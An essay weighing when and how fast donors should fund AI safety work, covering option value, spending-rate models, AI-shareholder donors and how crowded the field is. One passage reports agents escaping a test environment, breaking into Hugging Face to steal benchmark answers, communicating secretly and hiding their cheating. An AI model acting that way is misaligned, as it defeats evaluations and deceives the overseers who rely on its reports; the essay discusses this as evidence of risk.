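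Suppose a dam is worth $10 million, and the valley it would flood is worth either $18 million or nothing, with equal probability. The valley's expected value is $9 million, so building the dam is better if the planner must decide now. But if a survey will soon reveal the valley's true value, the planner can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth $18 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Ignoring any cost of delay, waiting is worth $14 million in expectation, $4 million more than building now, because building now destroys the chance to use what the survey finds.

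Launching a superintelligence that people can't switch off can't be undone. A company or government that expects to learn more about its safety therefore has a reason to hold off, even if launching now has a positive expected value. But a donor who funds the wrong research can't get her money back either. Irreversibility is thus a reason for caution about deploying AI, but it can also be a reason to wait before funding safety work.

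The donor is in a harder position than the planner because she could lose the chance to act while she waits. Suppose she can fund either of two lines of research, and only one will work. If she chooses now, she has a 50% chance of being right. If she waits five years, she will know which one works, but the critical period may arrive before then. Leaving investment growth aside, she should wait if the chance of that is less than 50%.

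But she may learn nothing by waiting if nobody funds the research that would settle the question. Suppose she could spend $20,000 on a one-year trial that would show which line works, then spend the remaining $80,000 on that line. With a 5% chance that the critical period comes during that year, she can expect to achieve 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, of what $100,000 spent on the right line would. Choosing a line at random today gives her 50%. She could leave the trials to other donors, but if they all do the same, nobody will find out which line works.

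Hanson's argument about the lumpiness of AI progress matters because information is useful only if it arrives before an irreversible catastrophe. If AI improves smoothly, weaker systems will reveal many of the problems while people can still fix them, but if it improves in one great leap, there may be no clear evidence of danger until the catastrophe happens.

### Have the warning signs appeared?

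In the exchange with Dai, a commenter asked whether people should start worrying only once they saw a superhuman AI trying to take over the world. Hanson said that a few people should watch for earlier signs, but that AGI wasn't "remotely close". Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them.

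Dai replied that the right sign to wait for depends on how hard the problems are and how long they take to solve, and that some people reasonably thought it had already appeared. A sign shortly before AGI might still help a funder with savings to spend, but it would be too late for a treaty. Dai admitted, however, to knowing of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades.

Hanson's confidence that AI was at least a century away no longer looks reasonable. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Ord considers it debatable whether AGI is already here. Hanson could still be right that a machine able to do everything people do is further off. He said in 2019 that no machine could do everything a cockroach does, and robots in 2026 still can't fold laundry at human speed.

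He had based his projection partly on AI researchers' impression that their own fields had advanced slowly over 20 years. He had said that such projections work only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and the tools and incentives have since changed enormously. He may have been right that AI advances mostly in small steps, but those steps can still come quickly.

Several of Hanson's conditions for starting work have now been met. Researchers have concrete systems to study. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought it was almost there, but Christiano now gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. Ord's median forecast is less than 20 years after the interview, so even a fairly cautious forecaster gives about even odds to something close to the scenario in which Hanson did not object to the research.

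Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Hanson had warned against trusting researchers who want more money for their own field, but these employees want their field to slow down. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that some critics suspect the real aim of such calls is to cut the huge cost of the race.

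Visible failures of control have appeared too, though people disagree about what they mean. In 2022 Hanson wrote that no existing system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Zvi reports in *AI #178* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. Zvi calls this severe misalignment that will get worse by default. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026), the economist Page also takes the incident as evidence that the problem has already arrived.

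The AI expert Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction from AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up their cheating. This behaviour meets Hanson's test because engineers can study it and try to prevent it, whether or not it counts as volition.

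The incident also supports Hanson in one respect, because it did limited damage and people found out about it. If most failures are like this, developers can learn from them as car makers learn from crashes. Zvi objects that companies catch these failures partly because current models don't try very hard to hide them, and he expects that to change. A record of catching small failures is therefore weak evidence that people will catch the dangerous ones.

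METR found faster progress at one company, but there is no sign yet of foom, in which a small team uses self-improving AI to outrun the rest of the world. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Another indicator Hanson has suggested is AI's share of the world's pay, which remains small. He proposed it as a sign of when to worry about AI displacing workers, but it would be a poor guide to when safety research should start. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. He gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within another ten years. AI could therefore be dangerously capable for years before it earned much of the world's pay.

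Hanson wrote about AI risk again in September 2026, in *Beware Othering AIs* on Overcoming Bias, but didn't discuss when safety work should start. He objects to treating AIs as barbarians whom people must enslave, and compares them to children who can learn to join civilisation. He accepts that they may need discipline while they are "young and immature", which is compatible with doing some work on controlling them now.

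## How fast should longtermist money be spent?

A foundation can spend part of its capital each year and invest the rest, whereas the donor has treated her choice between 2026 and 2035 as all or nothing. The foundation then has to decide how much to spend each year. If its investments don't grow, spending 1% a year leaves more than half of the money after fifty years, while spending 30% a year uses up 97% in ten. Recommended rates in models of spending on AI risk range from zero to 35%, mostly because the models assume different arrival dates for AI and different uses for money not spent by then.

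### The case for patience

In 2020, 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* described a group of longtermists who accept that humanity faces serious threats but expect later threats to be just as pressing. If so, the crucial moment to act probably lies ahead, and the main task now is to prepare for it. Patient longtermists therefore favour saving money for their successors, working out which problems matter most, building a lasting movement, and gaining useful skills. The economist Philip Trammell gave the most detailed quantitative argument for saving.

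Compound growth is part of the appeal of saving. At 5% a year above inflation, $100,000 becomes about $13 million in a century. But growth alone doesn't determine how much to save. If every doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, the best share of the fund to spend each year equals the funder's discount rate. This is the rate at which benefits count for less with each year of delay. The return on investments doesn't affect that share, because a higher return lets the fund spend more in every year, including this one.

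Someone who simply prefers to see good done sooner might discount at 5% and spend 5% of their money a year. A longtermist who gives future people equal weight discounts only for the chance that something will make the money useless. If that chance is 0.5% a year, she spends 0.5%.

A patient funder has a reason to spend even less when other donors are impatient. Suppose the patient funder holds $100 million and the other donors hold $900 million, of which they spend 5%, or $45 million, a year. The patient funder would like all the donors together to spend only $5 million a year from their combined $1 billion. The others already spend nine times that, so the patient funder should save everything until they have run down their money.

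This argument works only if other people's spending will fall. Michael Dickens (2020) tried several simple models in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, and they didn't strongly favour giving now or giving later. Giving later looked better with no outside spending and no growth in the movement, while faster growth or more outside spending favoured giving now. If safety work lowers the risk only temporarily, a funder should spend part of the budget in every period.

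A fund can also wait, as Hanson recommends, until useful work becomes possible. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that people in the sixteenth century could have done far less than people in 2020 to influence the use of quantum computers.

According to 80,000 Hours, everyone who took patient longtermism seriously still wanted to spend some money on current problems, usually including AI safety. Working on a real problem also helps a movement attract people and learn, so patient and urgent longtermists might not differ much on how to divide a budget.

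### What can happen to savings

Money that a funder sets aside can disappear. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, and charities that relied on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost that funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that some had to return money they had already received. A government could also seize or heavily tax a large fund.

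A donor who plans to give in twenty years may also no longer want to by then, and her heirs or trustees may have different aims. The Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of one's income, isn't legally binding. A donor can irrevocably give her money to a foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose, but then she can't change that purpose if it turns out to be a mistake.

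The money may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. All these dangers reduce the expected growth that makes saving attractive. If the donor's investments earn 5% a year but there is a 2% chance each year that the money is lost or becomes useless, the money's expected value after a century is about $1.7 million instead of $13 million.

The case for patience therefore depends heavily on AI timelines. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI implies a nearly 6% chance of it arriving each year, if that chance is constant over the next twelve years. If money stops being useful once transformative AI arrives, this risk alone cancels a 5% return, and under the simple rule above, the fund should spend nearly 6% of its money a year. If the median is only four years away, it should spend about 17%.

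### A simple model of one deadline

That rule treats each year's spending as doing good in that year, but safety research accumulates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) models this with a single fund that represents all donors. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest in the market. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and everyone dies unless the total research done by then has reached an unknown threshold.

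Dickens gives both unknowns a log-normal distribution, in which the true figure is as likely to be over twice the median as under half of it. Survivors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money left in the fund. The best plan maximises

(chance that research is sufficient when AGI arrives) × log(money left when AGI arrives)

averaged over all possible arrival dates. Spending more raises the chance of survival but leaves less money for afterwards.

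According to the model, the fund should spend nothing yet if AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade. Within a few decades of the median arrival date, it should spend about 30% of its capital per decade, or 3% a year. That was the peak rate for a median of 2050, which Dickens took from surveys. If the median is 100 years away, the fund should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. If the median is only ten years away, it should spend 5% a year for a decade and then 1–2%. Spending falls after the median because, in a log-normal distribution, if AGI hasn't arrived by then, that is evidence that it may be a long way off.

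The spending rate never exceeds 5%, even with a very early deadline, in large part because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft without this value, the fund spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything it had. Dickens added it because a fund with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety. But a longtermist should find the new assumption odd. The model values leftover money logarithmically, so losing half of it always reduces welfare by the same fixed amount, which should be trivial beside humanity's survival.

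The model also assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale. When a reader asked how it would treat labour, Dickens tried a version in which recruiting and training yield a 20% return and the field starts with 1% of the people it needs. With a median timeline of 2050, the result was that everyone recruits until 2050 and only then begins research, which would be a terrible plan if research takes time. Dickens doesn't believe the model is correct and uses it only to support the idea that shorter timelines mean faster spending.

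### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model. A single funder again controls all the money meant for AI risk, but this one cares only about the probability that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, which includes knowledge, trained people and safe AI systems, or influence over AGI developers, through personal relationships or policy.

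Money, research and influence are each stocks, like water in a tank. Write M for money, x for yearly spending on research and y for yearly spending on influence. With M′ for the rate at which M changes and r for the rate of return,

M′ = rM − x − y

Cook and Corlouer start the community's money, M, at $4 billion. They start its growth rate, r, at 20% a year because new donors had been adding money faster than the stock market alone could. The rate then falls to 8.5%.

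The stock of research, R, grows with spending and slowly goes out of date:

R′ = x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R

The exponent 0.3 means that returns diminish, so doubling a year's spending multiplies the new research by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The exponent α determines whether existing research makes further research easier or harder, and they set it at zero because they lacked evidence either way.

Influence, I, follows a similar equation:

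I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Influence has even steeper diminishing returns than research, but people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. Without further spending, influence halves in under three years and research in about 23. The factor c falls as more people compete to influence AI developers. They guess that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and will eventually buy 2% as much.

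Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how well research and the other input can replace each other. When ρ is 1, the two add up. As ρ falls, the scarcer one limits the total more. They choose 0.3 because they think safety is mainly a technical problem but that solutions are useless if developers don't adopt them.

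The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given level of preparedness is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. Extra preparedness helps a lot in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the last step adds up the chance of success over all possible dates, weighted by p(t), the probability density of arrival at time t:

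U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

The discount rate, d, is 2% a year, so success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. The rate accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the funder's work irrelevant. The computer then searches for the path of x and y that maximizes U.

Diminishing returns affect the result more than anything else in these equations. Ten times as much money buys only twice as much research in a year. Leaving aside interest and fading, a sum spent evenly over ten years therefore produces five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year, which is a strong reason not to hold everything back for a final rush. Diminishing returns also make investment growth much less valuable, because the extra money buys relatively little extra research.

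### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer describe three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and combine them with three median arrival dates for AGI. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, roughly half on research and half on influence.

| Safety problem | Chance of success in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
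|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Their figures for the hard problem with later medians vary slightly between passages, but all are under 10%. Actual spending was at most 3%. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If it meant to devote a sixth of its $17.8 billion to the problem, it spent less than 3% of that share that year.

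Spending should be fastest when the problem is hard and AGI is close, and slowest when the problem is hard and AGI is far away. This is because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. In the hard case, one extra unit of preparedness in 2022 added about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while a unit at the middle of the curve would add 1.25 points. A funder with decades to spare does better to build up capital until it can reach the middle, but one with eight years has to try to get there immediately. In the easy case, the funder starts close to the middle, so timing matters less.

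How much the spending rate matters depends on when AGI is expected and how hard safety is. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised U by 39% in relative terms when safety was of medium difficulty and the median forecast for AGI was 2030. When safety was hard and the median was 2050, it raised U by less than 2%, so a funder who spends too slowly in that case loses little.

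### How much depends on guesses

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook writes that each estimate got at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more.

A higher discount rate leads to faster spending, since there is less point in saving for years that may never matter. Cook and Corlouer tested rates from 0.5% to 5% in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A commenter thought that even 2% was far too high if it stood for existential risks other than AI. This objection is reasonable, because a 2% yearly risk compounds to 86% over a century, whereas Ord puts the total risk from everything except misaligned AI at about one in 15. But Cook and Corlouer's rate also covers lesser disasters that would disrupt the work, so it needn't match Ord's estimate.

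The best spending rate also depends on wealth. With ten times as much money, the funder can reach the steep part of the curve immediately, so it spends a much larger share each year, whereas with a tenth as much it saves first. Success, measured by U, grows more slowly than wealth. U is about 0.32 in the standard case, 0.67 with ten times the money and 0.22 with half.

If a late alarm makes it certain that AGI is six months away, and the funder can spend a tenth of its money in that time, U rises by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, the gain is 56%. The alarm also makes it better to spend faster beforehand, rather than save for it, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. Their inputs suggest that last-minute money works well only if earlier spending has produced research for it to build on. During the alarm, doubling the money available raises the new research by less than 4%,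 while doubling the research that already exists raises it by 23%.

When Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges, the recommended spending rates became much more moderate. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These results rest on few samples, but they are a better guide than any single cell in the table, because no funder knows which cell matches its situation.

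Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model that divides resources into things that grow, such as skills and trust, and direct work that soon becomes outdated, such as fitting safety features to current systems. In this model, the best share of capacity to put into direct work each year is 5–10% if the median date for AGI is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Spending peaks after AGI's most likely arrival date because the community's resources grow faster than the chance of AGI declines. The same commenter found this counterintuitive enough to count against the model. A movement growing at 20–40% a year gains a lot by waiting, but few movements sustain that rate for long.

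### Why the models disagree

The recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year in Dickens's 2021 model, but it reaches 5% even in the slowest case of Cook and Corlouer's main model. The largest cause of this difference is probably the value each model assigns to money left over when AGI arrives. That money is worth nothing in Cook and Corlouer's model, but it has value in Dickens's, so there every dollar spent on safety has a cost even if humanity survives.

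Late spending also works much better in Dickens's model because money becomes research immediately and at the same price, however much is spent. Cook and Corlouer's funder has to spread its spending out and keep replacing influence, which fades and grows more expensive. Dickens's model doesn't include influence.

The assumed growth rate widens the gap further. A fund that grows by 20% a year can spend a fifth of its capital each year and stay the same size, so Cook and Corlouer's highest spending rates are less extreme than they look. When they assumed growth of only 5%, the best spending rate was lower but still above the community's actual rate.

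A longtermist who cares overwhelmingly about survival should prefer Cook and Corlouer's objective. But their model has serious gaps of its own. Cook and Corlouer say its biggest weakness is probably that it leaves out research other people pay for. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, that AI can't speed up safety research, and that the returns to spending never change. Funders in 2022 had too few staff to vet grants and too few large projects to support, so a sudden jump to spending 30% a year might have wasted much of the money.

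### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar. More than half of it, $17 billion, belonged to Bankman-Fried, who lost it within weeks of their paper. Since then, AI companies have created far more wealth. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer estimated those pledges at $37.8 billion if the company kept its February valuation, more than the whole movement had in 2022.

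AGI forecasts have also moved earlier. In October 2022, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. The model's most urgent scenario had a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. Several forecasters now expect AGI at least that soon, and Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, putting it at "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year". The 2030 column was calculated for a funder with eight years left. A funder with the same median in December 2026 has about half as long, so its best spending rate is probably even higher if it can find good projects.

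A newer, much simpler model gives similar advice. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026), Dickens was deciding how fast to give away savings from a technology job. He assumes that money won't matter after a "singularity" and wants to spread his giving evenly over the years before it, since early gifts can compound and later ones benefit from better information. If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. Someone who thinks the two dates are equally likely would give 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five.

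With a full distribution and a median of seven years, the model's best plan is to give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The model leaves out investment returns. A reader objected that funds betting on AI had returned 50–100% a year. Dickens answered that past returns on that scale are no reason to expect more of the same, and that stocks that do very well for three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards.

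AI companies face the same choice with computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one calibration and from 25% to 14% in another. Early safety knowledge is valuable because it reduces the danger at every later stage. The figures depend on the calibration and the model is about companies, but the same reasoning applies to a fund that pays for research that will stay useful.

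Funders have also begun to talk about moving quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, and said in a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that the time to reduce the danger "may be short". In September it invited founders to start AI safety organisations, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build one at scale, according to *Open Thread 451*. These amounts show that the foundation wants to move faster, but not what share of its capital it spends.

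### Donors who own AI shares

Many of the largest potential donors hold their wealth in the AI companies whose progress worries them. If they expect AI to transform the economy, they also expect their shares to rise sharply, which gives them a new reason to wait before giving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist could plausibly grow her money 10- to 100-fold, and that markets haven't yet priced this in.

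In a simple comparison of giving now with giving later, a tenfold return makes waiting better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 90%. MacAskill and Davidson also reject the idea that AGI is a hard deadline for spending, arguing that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI improves extremely fast.

If returns diminish as steeply as Cook and Corlouer assume, a tenfold increase in everyone's money would only double the research it buys each year. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to change that. Organisations grow slowly because good staff are hard to find. A donor who could get as many capable AI systems to do research as she could pay for would avoid much of this problem. She could assign them to biodefence, information security, or the study of how AI systems work internally. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach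 Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor develop the idea of spending on AI labour and suggest that wealthy donors delegate much of their giving to others.

This plan works only if people are still in control when the spending starts and the AI workers can be trusted to do safety research. If those conditions fail, the savings can't help prevent a takeover. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up much. The plan makes more sense for someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and wants to improve what comes afterwards.

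In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Carol N reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that large donors might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50% instead. If the giving is spread evenly from August 2026, that is about 9–15% a year, compared with 1.5% on MacAskill's figure.

Carol N's main argument is that other donors own the same shares. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If she waits until her shares have risen tenfold, she can give $10 billion. But other donors may hold enough AI stock to give another $100 billion a year at today's prices, which will have grown to $1 trillion. She would then supply about 1% of the funding instead of half. If what she achieves depends on the fraction she supplies, the investment return cancels out, and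 all that matters is how many other donors have started giving by then.

The example makes waiting look worse than it is, since new donors won't all fund the same work. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, takes an estimate of $37–100 billion a year for philanthropy in general and tries to work out how much would remain for AI safety after delays and gifts to other causes. However much remains, donors who hold the same stock still can't grow their money faster than one another.

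Much of the new money may also arrive late. David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little in their first years of wealth because they are busy. According to Fortune (2026), many of them will probably use donor-advised funds, which give a tax deduction immediately and let the donor choose the charities later. Oliver Habryka, the founder of the funding platform Lightcone Commons, warns in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (in Zvi, 2026) that building a foundation takes years and that most philanthropists fail to give away large sums well.

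These delays strengthen the case for giving early. If the critical period comes before the new donors are ready, the people giving now will have supplied most of the useful money. If it comes later, the organisations they started will be able to absorb the larger gifts. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks that spending which allows better giving later will often be the best use of money now. Carol N replies that most good grants do this anyway.

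Shareholders have sometimes wanted to give sooner than they could. In 2025, before Anthropic's shares traded publicly, Manifund proposed that employees swap their financial interest in some shares with outside donors who had cash, so that charities would get the money immediately. Anthropic wasn't very interested. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers because many staff thought the company was worth more. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) still tied the next wave of donations to two stock market listings in September. Anthropic has since gone public (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

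Keeping AI shares is risky because they could lose most of their value. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety work would need money less urgently if AI had slowed down. This is partly right, since a fund full of AI shares is worth most if AI advances fastest. But fast progress also leaves the least time to spend the money, and a crash could bankrupt safety organisations that would still have years of useful work ahead.

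The donor with $100,000 should give everything now if large funders together are spending too slowly, and save everything if they are spending too fast, because her gift is too small to run into diminishing returns by itself. In 2021, large funders were spending at a rate of at most 3%, below nearly every rate recommended if AGI arrives as soon as forecasters now expect. If funding rises a lot later, her money would do more good today than it would then. Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that large donors already cover most of the obvious opportunities, but some political candidates and partisan groups can't accept certain institutional money and need donors like her.

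## Is AI risk too crowded or too hard for more urgent work to help?

In 2021 the large funders of AI safety were spending too slowly, which was a good reason for a small donor to give immediately. They have since multiplied their spending, and new money usually achieves less in a crowded field. Some critics also doubt that anyone can make AI much safer in the time left, or even tell whether safety work helps or harms. If they are right, the amount by which the donor's gift cuts the probability of catastrophe (c) could be close to zero or even negative.

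### Why later dollars do less

People tend to do the most promising work first. A common way to model this is to assume that each doubling of a field's total effort removes the same amount of risk. If k is that amount and N is the total effort so far, the benefit of all the work is

k × log₂ N

and one more unit of effort adds about

k ÷ (0.69 × N)

Doubling the resources in a field (N) therefore halves the value of the next unit, so the next donor to a field ten times as large achieves a tenth as much.

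A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that people often overlook diminishing returns when they divide a field's whole effect by the number of people in it. The commenter thinks 500 alignment researchers would have far more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. By the formula above, someone who joins a field of 1,100 people achieves about a seventh as much as the average member.

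N includes work from earlier years, so yearly funding can triple without cutting the next dollar's value to a third. If a field received $2 billion in all earlier years combined and receives another $2 billion this year, the next dollar is worth half as much as it was at the start of the year.

Logarithmic returns are only a rule of thumb. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so while a field is far from solving its problem, each dollar makes the next one more valuable. If AI safety is still at that stage, funding from other donors is a reason to give more.

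### How big the field has become

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks 13 philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which describes its growth in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

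| Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, all funders that Manifund tracks | no total | $570 million | $1.85 billion expected |
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving only | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving only | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans further towards AI, giving it 86% of its $34 million and biosecurity 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Governments also fund biosecurity through their health agencies, so these figures don't show which field is more neglected overall.

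The AI safety workforce is still small. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, an essay by an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers at 113 organisations. Roughly 600 do technical research and 500 work on governance, policy or advocacy. The count misses many academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

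Most employees of AI companies don't work on safety. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 staff. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. Safety's share of computing power also appears small, though the estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers only one week at one company.

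AI development attracts far more money. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion in two years. That is about six times as much per year as all of Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026, and the estimate excludes established companies.

The value of the next safety dollar depends on how much safety work people have already done and how much risk a doubling of that work would remove. The ratio of development spending to safety spending isn't part of that calculation, though people often cite it as proof that safety is neglected. Heavy spending on development matters indirectly, because it brings the critical period closer and may create new problems for safety researchers to solve.

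### What to count

The size of the field depends heavily on how it is defined. Chuzeville tried to count only strict AI safety and estimated funding of $220 million in 2025, less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for that year. A much broader definition would include Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it aims to build a safe superintelligence and has raised $8 billion, according to Singh. That is over four times what all the philanthropists expect to give this year, but the money may also help to build what safety researchers worry about.

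The OpenAI Foundation's spending on AI safety is also hard to estimate. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". The resilience programme covers pandemics and the protection of young users as well as model safety. Manifund guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety that year, but the foundation had published no list of its resilience grants by 1 November.

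These totals exclude political spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees in favour of AI safety became major funders in the US midterm elections.

To judge how crowded AI risk is, a donor should count only what could replace her own gift. If she wants to fund research on whether models sabotage their tests, a grant to protect teenagers from chatbots leaves that research as neglected as before.

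She should also consider whether money or people are scarcer. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same argument about the field: dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. That post is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the shortage. If it is right, though, the field is more crowded with money than with people. A large funder might have covered the donor's favourite project anyway, while the student would add labour that funders can't easily buy.

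Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, funding for the field would more than double from its 2026 total. In Chuzeville's base case, the money available rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $920 million of it. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. Either the field can responsibly use more than Chuzeville assumed, or some of the money is going to weaker projects or to work outside his definition.

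### Neglected problems in a crowded field

The objection that AI risk is no longer neglected weakens older estimates. Greaves and MacAskill based their 2021 case on a field whose only major foundation spent under $30 million a year. Philanthropists now expect to give about 60 times as much. If the value of the next dollar has fallen in proportion, then with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, AI safety's advantage over bednets shrinks from a factor of 4,000 to about 65. The true fall is probably smaller, since total effort has grown more slowly than yearly spending. AI safety still does better on these figures, but the guess about how well it works has much less room for error.

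Supporters reply that a crowded field can still contain problems that almost no one is working on. The funder Coefficient Giving describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and until recently AI had nothing similar. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, lists neglected areas outside traditional AI safety, including AI welfare, AI persuasion and the character that companies give AI systems. Some researchers say that preparing for an early arrival of AGI is also neglected.

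Suppose 200 people have worked for a year on one problem and five people on another, and that doubling the effort on either would remove the same amount of risk. The next person would then achieve 40 times as much on the second problem as on the first. That is a good reason to consider how many people work on each problem, not just the total for the whole field.

But someone could give the same reply about almost any crowded problem, because any problem looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Nobody may be working on a problem because the people who looked at it saw no way to make progress. Before funding an idea that nobody works on, a donor should find out whether experts have overlooked it or tried it and given up.

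An evaluator that needs to criticise AI companies may have few independent sources of money, even in a year when total funding triples. According to the July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and AI's growing fame hasn't yet attracted many new ones.

### Too late or too early

Critics also question whether the problem is tractable. They argue that if AGI is near, nobody has time to do much about it. If it is far away, it will work differently from current systems, so today's research will be obsolete.

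Let b be the share of a project's potential that it achieves if AGI comes early, and a the share that it keeps if AGI comes late. With q as the probability of the early case, the project's expected value is

q × b + (1 − q) × a

as a fraction of its full potential. For the dilemma to work, both a and b have to be close to zero. If each is 0.3, the project keeps 30% of its value whatever q is. That makes it less attractive, but far from useless.

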